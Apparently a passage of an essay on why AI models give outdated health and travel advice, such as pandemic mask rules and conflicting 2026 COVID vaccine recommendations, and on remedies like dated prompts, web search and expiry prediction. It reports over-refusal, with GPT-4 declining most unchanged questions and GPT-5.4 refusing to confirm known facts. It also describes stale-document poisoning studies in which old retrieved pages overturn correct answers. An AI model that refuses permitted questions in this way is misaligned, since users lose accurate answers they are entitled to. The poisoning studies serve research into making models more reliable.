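| Visitor to a US hospital | Usually none, but the hospital can set its own rule | Mostly left to the hospital | Varies by hospital and ward | Often low, but patients' risk may be high |
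| Visitor to Japan | None, then or earlier | Left to the individual since March 2023, with exceptions | Many people wear one | Depends on the visitor |

For the healthy traveler, three of the standards favor going without a mask and one weakly favors wearing one. A chatbot would be accurate if it mentioned the CDC recommendation, though leaving it out would probably not harm anybody. The serious mistake would be to claim that the airline can refuse to let the traveler board without a mask.

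The transplant patient takes drugs that weaken the immune system and make vaccines less effective. By June 2023, doctors could also no longer offer such patients a protective antibody. "Wear a good mask on the plane" was therefore sound advice, although hardly any other passengers were following it. A model that still followed the norms of 2021 might give this patient better advice than one that had learned only what most passengers did in 2023.

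The right answer for the hospital visitor may depend on the hospital. Several states had lifted their mask orders for healthcare settings only that spring, and some hospitals kept their own rules. A flat "yes" or "no" would be a guess, so the useful answer is to bring a mask and check with the ward. The answer should also consider the patient's risk rather than the visitor's, because the patient is the person most likely to be harmed.

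Japan never had a general legal requirement to wear a mask. In March 2023 its government left the decision to individuals, while still recommending masks in places such as hospitals and crowded trains, and many people kept wearing them. A model that repeated American advice from 2021 would tell a visitor to Japan to pack masks. That advice would be useful, but only by luck, and the model would be wrong if it added that the law required them. A model whose answers reflected American habits of 2023 could make the opposite mistake and tell the visitor that nobody wears masks anymore.

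The wording of a question often shows which standard matters most. "Do I have to wear a mask?" is about the law or the hospital's policy, "Should I?" is mostly about risk, and "Will I look odd?" is about common practice. A model misleads the user when it answers one of these questions as if it were another, for example by presenting a recommendation as a requirement. Someone who wants help planning a wedding or a vacation has asked none of them, so it is hard to judge whether an unprompted COVID-19 reminder is appropriate. It probably is if the user has mentioned a grandmother on chemotherapy, but without a detail like that it is probably clutter.

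### Did the norm change, or only its conditions?

Calling advice outdated assumes that people's standards have changed, which may not be true. People might have believed all along that one should protect others in an emergency, and stopped wearing masks when the emergency was over.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, set out in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), helps to separate these possibilities. In her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it there on two conditions:

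- They expect enough other people to follow it. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
- They believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it, and might penalize them if they don't. This is a normative expectation.

Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when no one is following it. Moral norms are different in her account, because people who hold them are inclined to follow them whatever others do.

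In 2021, the transport order more or less guaranteed that other passengers on a plane would be wearing masks. After the order ended, passengers could see bare faces around them. Anyone who had worn a mask on the understanding that everybody else would do the same now had a reason to stop, and each person who stopped gave others a reason to stop too. Masks could disappear from a cabin in this way even if no passenger had changed their mind about what people owe one another.

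Conditions had also changed by 2023. Most Americans had some immunity from vaccination, infection or both, and a drug was available for people at high risk. If the norm was really "wear a mask when the virus is new and hospitals are filling up", it had stopped applying without becoming any weaker.

The other view is that people's judgments changed too. Many came to give more weight to personal liberty, children's missed schooling, and the money and effort that precautions required. Some had done so from the start.

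A 2021 paper by Maja Graso, Fan Xuan Chen and Tania Reynolds on the moralization of the COVID-19 response gives this view some support. In one experiment, Americans found harms such as public shaming, deaths and police abuse of power more acceptable when they resulted from efforts to limit COVID-19's effects on health than from other efforts, such as protecting the economy. In a second, New Zealanders rated a research proposal less favorably if it questioned the country's policy of eliminating the virus than if it questioned abandoning that policy, though both versions described equally detailed methods. So at least some people were not simply weighing harms against benefits, and a shift in their attitudes would be a change in values. However, the experiments took place during the pandemic and don't show whether those attitudes later faded.

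Most mandates ended soon after the Omicron wave. By then many people were vaccinated and the average infection was less severe, so we can't tell from the timing whether people had changed their minds or were responding to the new conditions. A clearer test would be a second emergency as bad as the first, which Omicron was not.

People's later behavior is also mixed evidence. TIME's *The Pandemic Didn't Really Change How Americans Think About Sickness* describes a country that had largely gone back to working through illness. Eric Shattuck, who studies how people behave when they are sick, attributes this partly to policy. The share of private-industry workers with paid sick time rose only from 75% in March 2020 to 77% in March 2022. Even in 2020, in a survey of people with COVID-like symptoms, about 42% of those who turned out to have COVID-19 had worked while sick, at home or in person,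 as had 63% of those with another respiratory illness. The norm of staying home was evidently weaker in practice than the advice of the time suggested, and a model that learned mainly from that advice could overestimate it.

Yuka Manabe, an infectious-disease specialist at Johns Hopkins, told TIME that although far fewer people were wearing masks, they seemed quicker to put one on when they had symptoms. That would fit a norm that survives in a narrower form, where people wear a mask when they might infect somebody. But this is one doctor's impression, and people who visit a hospital are more likely than most to wear a mask there.

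The two views imply different faults in an old model. If only the conditions changed, the model learned advice without the condition it depended on, and advice that states the condition ("during a bad wave", "if you're coughing") will not go out of date. If values changed, even a model that knew the current infection rate could give advice that struck people as too strict, because it would still weigh liberty and schooling as many official sources did in 2021. Conditions and values probably both changed, but nobody has measured how much of the difference is due to each.

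### Do masks work?

If masks don't reduce infections, "consider a mask" was bad advice in 2021 as well as 2023. The best-known evidence that they don't is a Cochrane review published in January 2023, which covered 78 randomized trials of physical measures against respiratory viruses, including masks and handwashing. According to NEJM Journal Watch, only six of the trials took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and participants often did not follow the instructions.

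For masks in the community, the review pooled six trials that used laboratory tests to confirm influenza or COVID-19. The relative risk was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.42). A relative risk of 1 means that the groups assigned to wear masks were infected at the same rate as the groups that weren't. The interval runs from a 28% reduction in risk to a 42% increase. The review concluded that surgical masks probably make "little or no difference" and that the value of N95 masks, which fit tightly and filter fine particles, is "very uncertain" (quoted in University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2023).

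Many commentators took this to mean that masks don't work. Tom Jefferson, the review's lead author, told an interviewer that there was no evidence that masks made any difference. Bret Stephens of *The New York Times* wrote that the mandates had done nothing, and Scientific American lists other, similar headlines.

Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading inaccurate and misleading in *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023). She said the trials had tested programs to promote masks, with inconclusive results, and so could not show whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk. In the most heavily weighted trial of community masking, 42.3% of people in the group encouraged to wear masks did so, compared with 13.3% in the other group.

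A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that wearing a mask lowers the wearer's own risk by a fraction *e* and does nothing for anyone else. If a share w₁ of one group and w₀ of the other wear masks, the trial should find a relative risk of

RR = (1 − e·w₁) / (1 − e·w₀)

With the shares from that trial, a mask that cut the wearer's risk by half would give a risk ratio of 0.789/0.934, or about 0.84, so a trial of the program would find a reduction of only 16%. If the six pooled trials had had the same uptake, their interval could not have ruled out either a mask that cut the wearer's risk by 85% or a useless one. Uptake differed between trials, and masks may also protect people nearby, so the calculation only illustrates how a program can show a weak result even when masks strongly protect the people who wear them.

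Sensible Medicine's *The Cochrane Mask Fiasco*, by contrast, criticizes mask policy. It complains that officials pressed masks on the public, including children, without randomized evidence, and accuses Cochrane's leadership of meddling with the review. *Cochrane U-turn on masks*, from Trust the Evidence, a newsletter that Jefferson co-writes, says that the editor issued her statement under pressure from a *New York Times* writer. On the other side, Science-Based Medicine's *The Cochrane Mask Fiasco* argues that Cochrane's way of ranking evidence can produce misleading results.

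Cochrane had hoped to get the review's summary reworded. After talks with the authors, it decided that the changes would not affect the review's scientific integrity, and in June 2024 it announced that it was no longer seeking them. The authors' wording stayed, but the trials were no more conclusive than before.

The critics have a strong point about policy. The effect of a mask mandate depends on how many people wear masks, so a trial with 42% uptake is quite a good guide to what a similar program would achieve, but a poor one for a transplant patient who plans to wear a well-fitting N95 for an entire flight. For that patient, laboratory evidence on filtration carries more weight, since an N95 must stop at least 95% of the particles in a standard test. In 2023, it was defensible to tell someone that "a good mask may lower your risk." The evidence wasn't strong enough to support saying either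 "masks have been proven to prevent infection in the community" or "masks don't work."

### The costs of too much and too little caution

Even an uncertain benefit can justify a cheap precaution. Let p be a person's chance of catching COVID-19 in some situation, e the fraction by which a precaution lowers it, H the harm an infection would do, and c the burden of the precaution. Considering only that person, the precaution is worth taking if

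e · p · H > c

A healthy traveler and a transplant patient on the same flight may have about the same e, p and c, but H is far larger for the patient. A model that gives both the same answer will be wrong for one of them unless c is negligible. Advice from 2021 is also based on the value of H at that time, when fewer people had immunity.

The harm done by excess caution depends on the precaution. Wearing an unneeded mask on a flight causes a few hours of mild discomfort, while five unneeded days of isolation can cost someone a week's wages. Following a 2021 model's outdated advice to isolate for ten days would have cost little for an office worker who could work from home. But only 62% of service workers had paid sick time in 2022, according to TIME, and only about 40% of the lowest-paid workers in private industry did. Outdated isolation advice would therefore do the most harm to the people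 least able to afford the lost pay.

Critics of the restrictions would add harms that are harder to count, such as missed schooling, isolation among old people, and the habit of treating ordinary contact as a danger. Some of these objections were to compulsion. A chatbot can't compel anybody, but a user who believes its false statement that the law requires a mask will think there is no choice. Outdated reminders may also reduce trust, because people who know a reminder is years out of date may discount the next piece of health advice, even if it is good. This is plausible, but none of the studies of chatbots' COVID-19 answers described earlier measured it.

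Too little caution tends to do rarer but more serious harm than too much, and it is harder for the user to notice. Someone told to wear a mask on a plane will see at the gate that few others are wearing one, but a transplant patient told that masks are a thing of the past will see nothing to suggest that the advice is wrong. This is a reason to lean toward caution for people at high risk, but it doesn't justify adding a warning to every answer about vacation plans.

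Disability advocates object to basing each person's precautions on their own risk. They argue that when everyone else stops taking precautions, people at high risk have to protect themselves alone or stay away from shops, trains and clinics. On this view, the inequality above omits the most important term, the harm to other people. Parents of children with disabilities took a version of this argument to court in Virginia after the state made masks optional in schools. In March 2022, a federal judge ruled in *Seaman v. Virginia* that the state's order did not stop those children's schools from requiring some masking around them as an accommodation.

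That ruling offers a middle position that suits advice as well as policy. It left masks optional for most pupils but still allowed a requirement where a particular child needed one. A chatbot could similarly tell the healthy traveler that masks are optional, but that it might be kind to wear one when sitting next to someone who has asked for it. Advocates would rightly say that this still puts the burden on the vulnerable person to ask. Critics could fairly reply that nobody can organize all of public life around the highest-risk person who might be present.

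### When official advice has more than one source

So far "official recommendation" has meant CDC's. That was a reasonable shorthand in 2023. For COVID-19 vaccines it stopped being one in 2025.

Until 2025, CDC recommended vaccination for nearly everyone aged six months or older, usually following the votes of its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the committee's members in June 2025. That September, the new committee voted to make vaccination an individual decision (HHS, *ACIP Recommends COVID-19 Immunization Based on Individual Decision-making*, 2025), and CDC adopted the change in October. Jim O'Neill, then CDC's acting director, said "Informed consent is back" (ABC News, 2025) and argued that the blanket recommendation had discouraged doctors from discussing risks and benefits with individual patients. By November, CDC's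 *Interim Clinical Considerations* (2025) applied individual decision-making to everyone aged six months or older.

Some states then began issuing their own advice. According to Live Science's *Who is eligible for this year's COVID vaccine?*, seven northeastern states formed a public health collaborative, and a West Coast alliance recommended the vaccine for everyone aged 65 or older, for younger people with risk factors and their close contacts, and for anyone else who wanted protection. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health advised vaccinating all children aged 6 to 23 months, in line with the northeastern group and the main medical societies.

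In March 2026 a federal court ruling restored the recommendations that had been in place before June 2025, according to the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases, which welcomed the ruling. A judge also blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving on the vaccine committee. The administration appealed. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order was keeping the committee from meeting at all (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The appeals judges also had doubts about the order, and one could not tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

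Meanwhile, CDC had changed its published advice again. Its *Interim Clinical Considerations for Use of COVID-19 Vaccines in the United States* (2025), as updated on 23 September 2026, recommends the 2026–27 vaccine for all adults and for children with moderately or severely weakened immune systems. It leaves the decision for other children to parents and clinicians.

Four medical societies had published their own advice three weeks earlier. Neergaard (2026), in *Top US doctors offer updated flu and COVID vaccine recommendations*, describes it along with the Food and Drug Administration's approvals, which cover only people aged 65 or older and younger people with a condition that raises their risk. American Medical Association's *COVID-19 vaccine recommendations for children and adolescents* gives the pediatricians' version in more detail. The answers for four people in the autumn of 2026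 look like this:

| Person | FDA approval | CDC | Medical societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 70-year-old | Yes | Recommended | Recommended, with a second dose after six months |
| Healthy 35-year-old | No | Recommended | Recommended by family physicians |
| Healthy 10-year-old | No | Decide with a clinician | Offer it if a parent wants it |
| Healthy 18-month-old | No | Decide with a clinician | Recommended by pediatricians |

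For healthy adults under 65, CDC and the family physicians now agree, and both go further than the FDA's approval. Doctors can legally give a vaccine outside its approved use, and CDC's guidance marks such uses as off-label. The sharpest disagreement is over toddlers, and a parent who asks for the current guidance could get two different answers, both correct.

Sources disagree even on whether CDC has a current recommendation. In the interview *Who Recommends COVID-19 Vaccines Without ACIP?*, McCrear and Goad (2026) report that COVID-19 vaccines need a CDC recommendation every season and that this season's lacks one because ACIP, the agency's advisory committee, isn't functioning. Goad, a pharmacy professor, tells providers to follow the medical societies instead. CDC does recommend this season's vaccine on its web page, but says its advice reflects the immunization schedule as of July 2025.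 Both accounts make sense if CDC has applied an old schedule to a new vaccine without a new vote. A few days before the interview appeared, Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the agency had stopped making decisions on vaccines.

A chatbot can still answer the toddler's parent accurately by naming each body and what it recommends. If it is instructed to give "the official advice", somebody first has to decide whose advice counts. Pharmacy rules also differ by state. In September, Walgreens was offering the shots without a prescription everywhere except Arizona and Oregon, according to Neergaard.

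CDC's advice for healthy adults weakened in the autumn of 2025 and has since returned to what it was, whereas the mask norm tightened and then relaxed. If each model gave the advice that was current at its cutoff, one whose training text ended in July 2025 would give a healthy 35-year-old CDC's present recommendation. One whose text ended that November would call it an individual decision, which is further from the current advice even though the model is newer.

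## What makes a model answer by today's rules?

A model is most likely to answer by today's rules when its prompt includes the current rule and the date the old one stopped applying. Adding only a date or a warning about the model's training cutoff helps less, because neither supplies the current rule. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on mask rules, so the evidence comes from tests on statutes, medical advice, officeholders and historical events.

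Suppose someone about to fly within the United States in June 2023 asks a model with a September 2021 cutoff, "Do I need a mask on my flight?" A good answer would be that no federal rule has required one since April 2022, though CDC still recommends masks in indoor transport hubs. On its own, the model would probably answer that federal rules require a mask. Its developer could train it on newer text or tune it to answer as of a later year. The remedies below mostly leave the model unchanged and alter the prompt or what the user sees.

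### A cutoff warning

The simplest remedy is for the model to add a sentence such as "My information ends in September 2021, so please check the current rules." This is honest and gives the traveler a reason to doubt the model's "yes." But the traveler still has to find the rule, and one in a hurry may pack a mask without checking.

A warning is also less useful if it appears on nearly everything. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, asked GPT-4 questions whose answers they had checked for both 2018 and 2021. GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between those years, but also 79% of those whose answers had stayed the same. A traveler who sees the same warning on most stable facts has little reason to take it more seriously on a mask rule.

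Other models warn too rarely. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) asked two models 115 questions about German laws that had changed after the models' cutoffs. They told each model to reply with a fixed sentence if it lacked the information to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave that reply 22 times, and ChatGPT-5.1 never gave it.

Even a model that reliably flags gaps in its knowledge could state an expired mask rule with confidence. The September 2021 model has no gap to flag, because it learned an answer that used to be right.

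A model's warning about its knowledge cutoff can be wrong. In the OpenAI forum thread *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users report that a built-in prompt gives GPT-5.4 a cutoff of June 2024, and that the model then won't confirm anything later. One user reports getting news from it up to June 2025 without a web search. If they are right, the model was refusing to confirm things it had learned. A model trained on text about the end of the mask order could likewise refuse to confirm that the order had ended.

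### Today's date in the prompt

A developer can put the current date at the start of every conversation. Anthropic does this in Claude's web and mobile apps, but not for developers who use its API, according to its *System prompts* page. Given a date in June 2023, the model in the example could work out that its training text ended 21 months earlier.

The model could not infer from its training text whether the government had since dropped the mask order, kept it or made it stricter. The last official change in that text was the CDC's return to recommending indoor masks during the Delta wave, so a model that extrapolated from recent events might even have predicted more rules.

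The best-known test of dated prompts asks models to go back in time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model that their memory ended on 31 December of some earlier year. They then asked questions that the models should answer differently if they really ignored everything later. The success rates, averaged over the three models and two versions of the prompt, were:

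| What the model had to ignore | Questions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that later changed | 675 | 82.5% |
| A new word or a word's new meaning | 303 | 70.0% |
| An event that affected the answer indirectly | 689 | 19.2% |

The Tokyo Olympics are an example of the last kind. A model with no information from after 2018 should answer that the Games will take place in 2020, as scheduled. But the models usually gave answers that depended on the later event, such as 2021 in this case, even though the question didn't mention the pandemic.

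Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% with one prompt and 70% with the other, compared with 15% and 13% for DeepSeek-V3. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on these questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the reasoning brought up later events. Having the model first restate its cutoff in one short sentence raised the figure to 64.6%. Their starting figure of 50.5% is far above the 14% that Gao and colleagues got from GPT-4o with the same prompt, perhaps because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff.

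These rates don't measure how well a date would work for the traveler. Rewinding means getting a model to answer without using something it has learned, but the traveler needs an answer that reflects a court ruling missing from the model's training data. Rewinding could still give the traveler the right answer by accident. If the prompt gave the year as 2019, the model would presumably answer that no mask was needed, because the pandemic hadn't started.

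The tests also leave out norms like masking, almost by design. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o write the indirect questions and told it to avoid facts that "change back and forth" and to choose ones that had changed once and stayed changed.

A date is more likely to help a model that has learned the newer rule but doesn't use it, as with Llama 2 and its answers for 2022, but even then it may not be enough. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) took 50 recommendations and rules with known end dates. They showed models a document from when each one applied, then asked the same question as of a date before the end date and a date after it. The right answer was to follow the document only for the earlier date.

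Changing only the date in the prompt changed the answers little. When the prompt also said when the old document stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched correctly in 47, or in all 50 when the end date was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. So a model given a 2021 page about masks and the date "10 June 2023" may still give a traveler the wrong answer. Adding "this order applied until 18 April 2022" would probably fix it, at least with a large model.

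### Web search

Web search adds text from related pages to the prompt. That text can include the news that the order has ended, which the warning and the date don't provide.

A search can also return a page from 2021 that nobody has corrected. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts such as who led a country or company at the end of 2024, with and without a paragraph about somebody who had held the position earlier. The outdated paragraph lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.5% to 61.8% and Qwen2.5 72B's from 54.7% to 38.8%. Accuracy fell even further when the question was about the past and the paragraph was about the present. Microsoft's Phi-4 dropped from 47.8% to 10.0%. A page of current rules could similarly mislead a model when someone asks today whether an airline was entitled to turn them away in 2021.

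Ahmed and colleagues looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. A single outdated document, labeled with its year, overturned 30% of those answers for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, still switched away from 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so their answers depend heavily on what the search finds.

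The model with the September 2021 cutoff is at a greater disadvantage than the models in that experiment because it never learned the correct answer. An old airline page would match what the model had learned about masks on planes, so the user would see a wrong answer with a source cited for it.

The German statute study shows how search works on rules that have really changed. In one question, a tenant objects by email to a landlord's notice in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the tenant would have needed a signed letter, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. Prior and colleagues had a language model write the questions from dated versions of six German statutes, and legal experts accepted 312 of 697. The 115 questions about changes after the cutoff produced these results:

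| Correct outcomes | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Statutes filtered by date, two methods | 83% and 83% | 83% and 87% |

Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so even 47% is poor. Without search, neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning for any question. Search helped Claude far more than ChatGPT. With it, Claude fully applied the right version of the law in 56% of answers, and ChatGPT did so in 17%. Neither model was required to search, so ChatGPT may have searched less often.

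In the date-filtered systems, a program picked the date out of the question, discarded every version of a statute that was not in force on that date, and searched only the rest. Removing the filter substantially reduced accuracy. The two methods of finding the right paragraph did about equally well, which suggests that the filter mattered more than the search method.

A similar system for the flight question would need an archive of federal orders with their start and end dates. Such an archive is feasible for mandates and could also include the CDC's recommendations. It would not work for social norms, which have no recorded end date.

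Ordinary web pages rarely have such dates. Ahmed and colleagues tried ranking newer documents higher, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. An airline page from 2021 might have a 2023 date because the airline had redesigned its website.

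### Predicting which facts expire

Another approach is to estimate how long a fact will stay true, and to stop stating it once that time is probably up. Zhang and Choi tried this in 2023 on small question-answering models from before the chatbot era. Let c be a model's confidence in its answer, m the time since its training and d the predicted lifetime of the fact. Their main method works out to

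adjusted confidence = c × P(d > m)

where P(d > m) is the probability that the fact lasts longer than the time that has passed. In their illustration, a model trained in 2018 answers two questions in 2021. Its confidence about the world's tallest building drops only from 90% to 85%, because that record tends to last for years. Its confidence about who sang at the Super Bowl drops from 80% to 8%.

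The adjustment made confidence a better guide to accuracy. The average gap between the two fell from 0.27 to 0.13 for one system and from 0.43 to 0.24 for another. About 65% of the predicted lifetimes were within three years of the true lifetime, but that margin would be too coarse for many pandemic rules.

For the flight question, suppose the model is 90% confident that masks are required and gives the order a 20% chance of lasting another 21 months. Its adjusted confidence would be 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, so it could withhold the answer. The traveler wouldn't get a false "yes", but they still wouldn't learn the current rule.

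The 20% is invented, and a model in 2021 probably couldn't have estimated the figure well. Zhang and Choi's system learned from records of facts that change fairly regularly, such as sports teams and officeholders, and from durations mentioned in news stories. Neither source would have contained much about how long a nationwide mask order lasts. The method also ignores how long a fact has already been true. The transport order was seven months old at the model's cutoff, which might have made its end more likely.

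Predicting whether an answer has changed may be more useful for deciding when to search. Zhang and Choi had one system search only when the answer had probably changed. It searched for 46% of the questions and got 20.5% right, compared with 19.6% for a system that always searched. Both scores are low by today's standards.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) later looked for signs of expired facts inside six models. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, they trained simple detectors on the numbers a model computes as it answers. Given one fact that had changed since training and one that hadn't, the detectors picked out the changed one 83% to 95% of the time. Methods based on the model's confidence or on signs that an answer was wrong did so only 49% to 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This fits the worry that a model can state an old mask rule as confidently as a current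 one.

When two models with different cutoffs got identical questions, the detectors responded only to the model that had missed the change, so they were not just reacting to the wording. However, the facts all concerned heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners, roles in which one person regularly replaces another, whereas a mask order ends without being replaced. Using such a detector also requires access to the model's internals, and it would not supply the new rule.

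An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out longer tasks, may keep a store of facts and can retire old ones. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system in which a new fact replaces the stored one about the same subject and property. Turning off this replacement reduced the system's accuracy on changing facts from 99% to 33%. The method would suit the transport order, since the agent would replace "required" with "not required" as soon as it read about the ruling. When a custom fades, the agent has no new fact to store, so the old entry would stay.

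### Conditional answers

A model can also state the rule, its date and the circumstances in which it applies. For the flight, the answer might be: "As of September 2021, a federal order required masks on US flights because of COVID-19. It may have ended since, and your airline can tell you whether it still applies. If you're at higher risk, you may want to wear one anyway."

Everything in the answer was still true in June 2023. Unlike a warning that only mentions the model's training cutoff, the answer identifies the rule that might have changed and includes whom to ask. It also keeps the law separate from the traveler's own risk, so the health advice still applies even though the order has ended.

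That answer is still not what the traveler wanted, and someone skimming it might remember only that an order required masks. The model also has to know the date and the conditions, which much of its training text would have left out. A condition can also be too vague to use, as "during the pandemic" would have been in June 2023, when the official emergencies were over but the virus was still circulating.

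Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with end dates gives some indirect support for conditional wording, because it shows that large models can apply a rule correctly when the text includes the rule's end date. Organizations could help by adding an end date to old guidance instead of leaving it online unchanged. But in September 2021 nobody knew when the mask order would end. The experiment also didn't test how people read conditional answers. Researchers could test this by giving travelers either a conditional answer or a plain one with a cutoff warning, and comparing how many find the current rule.

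Conditional wording works best with search. A model that found the court ruling could answer, "No, the federal order ended on 18 April 2022, but CDC still recommends masks in indoor transport hubs." A later model trained on this answer would learn both that the order had existed and that it had ended.

### What developers now tell their models

Current instructions combine several of these remedies. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the text that Claude Opus 5 has received in the company's apps since 9 November 2026. Under these instructions, the model's reliable cutoff is the end of May 2026, and it should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today. On current events, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be out of date and point to web search. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant, and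 neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check.

Under those instructions, the September 2021 model would ideally have told the traveler that masks were required at its cutoff, that the rule might have changed, and that a search would show the current one. This is close to a conditional answer. But the model would first have to treat the mask rule as something that could have changed, and the prompt gives current officeholders as its example. The instruction might also fail to prevent a leftover COVID-19 reminder in a vacation plan, because the user hasn't asked about the rules.

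OpenAI gives developers more general advice. On a help page, it says that knowledge of current events varies by model, refers developers to a list of knowledge cutoffs and suggests its search tools for anything newer. A company with a travel assistant built on an older model would therefore have had to connect it to a search tool or supply the current rules itself.

Anthropic also writes some newer facts into the prompt. For example, it tells Claude that it suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, after the training text had ended. It also tells Claude to recommend one eating-disorder helpline instead of another that has been permanently disconnected. A similar line about the court ruling could have corrected the flight answer in 2023, if someone at the company had thought to add it.

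For doses of children's over-the-counter medicines, by contrast, the prompt requires Claude to find the product's label through web search and forbids it to give a number from memory if it can't. A similar instruction for travel rules would make Claude search every time it was asked the mask question, even if nobody at the company had noticed that the order had ended.
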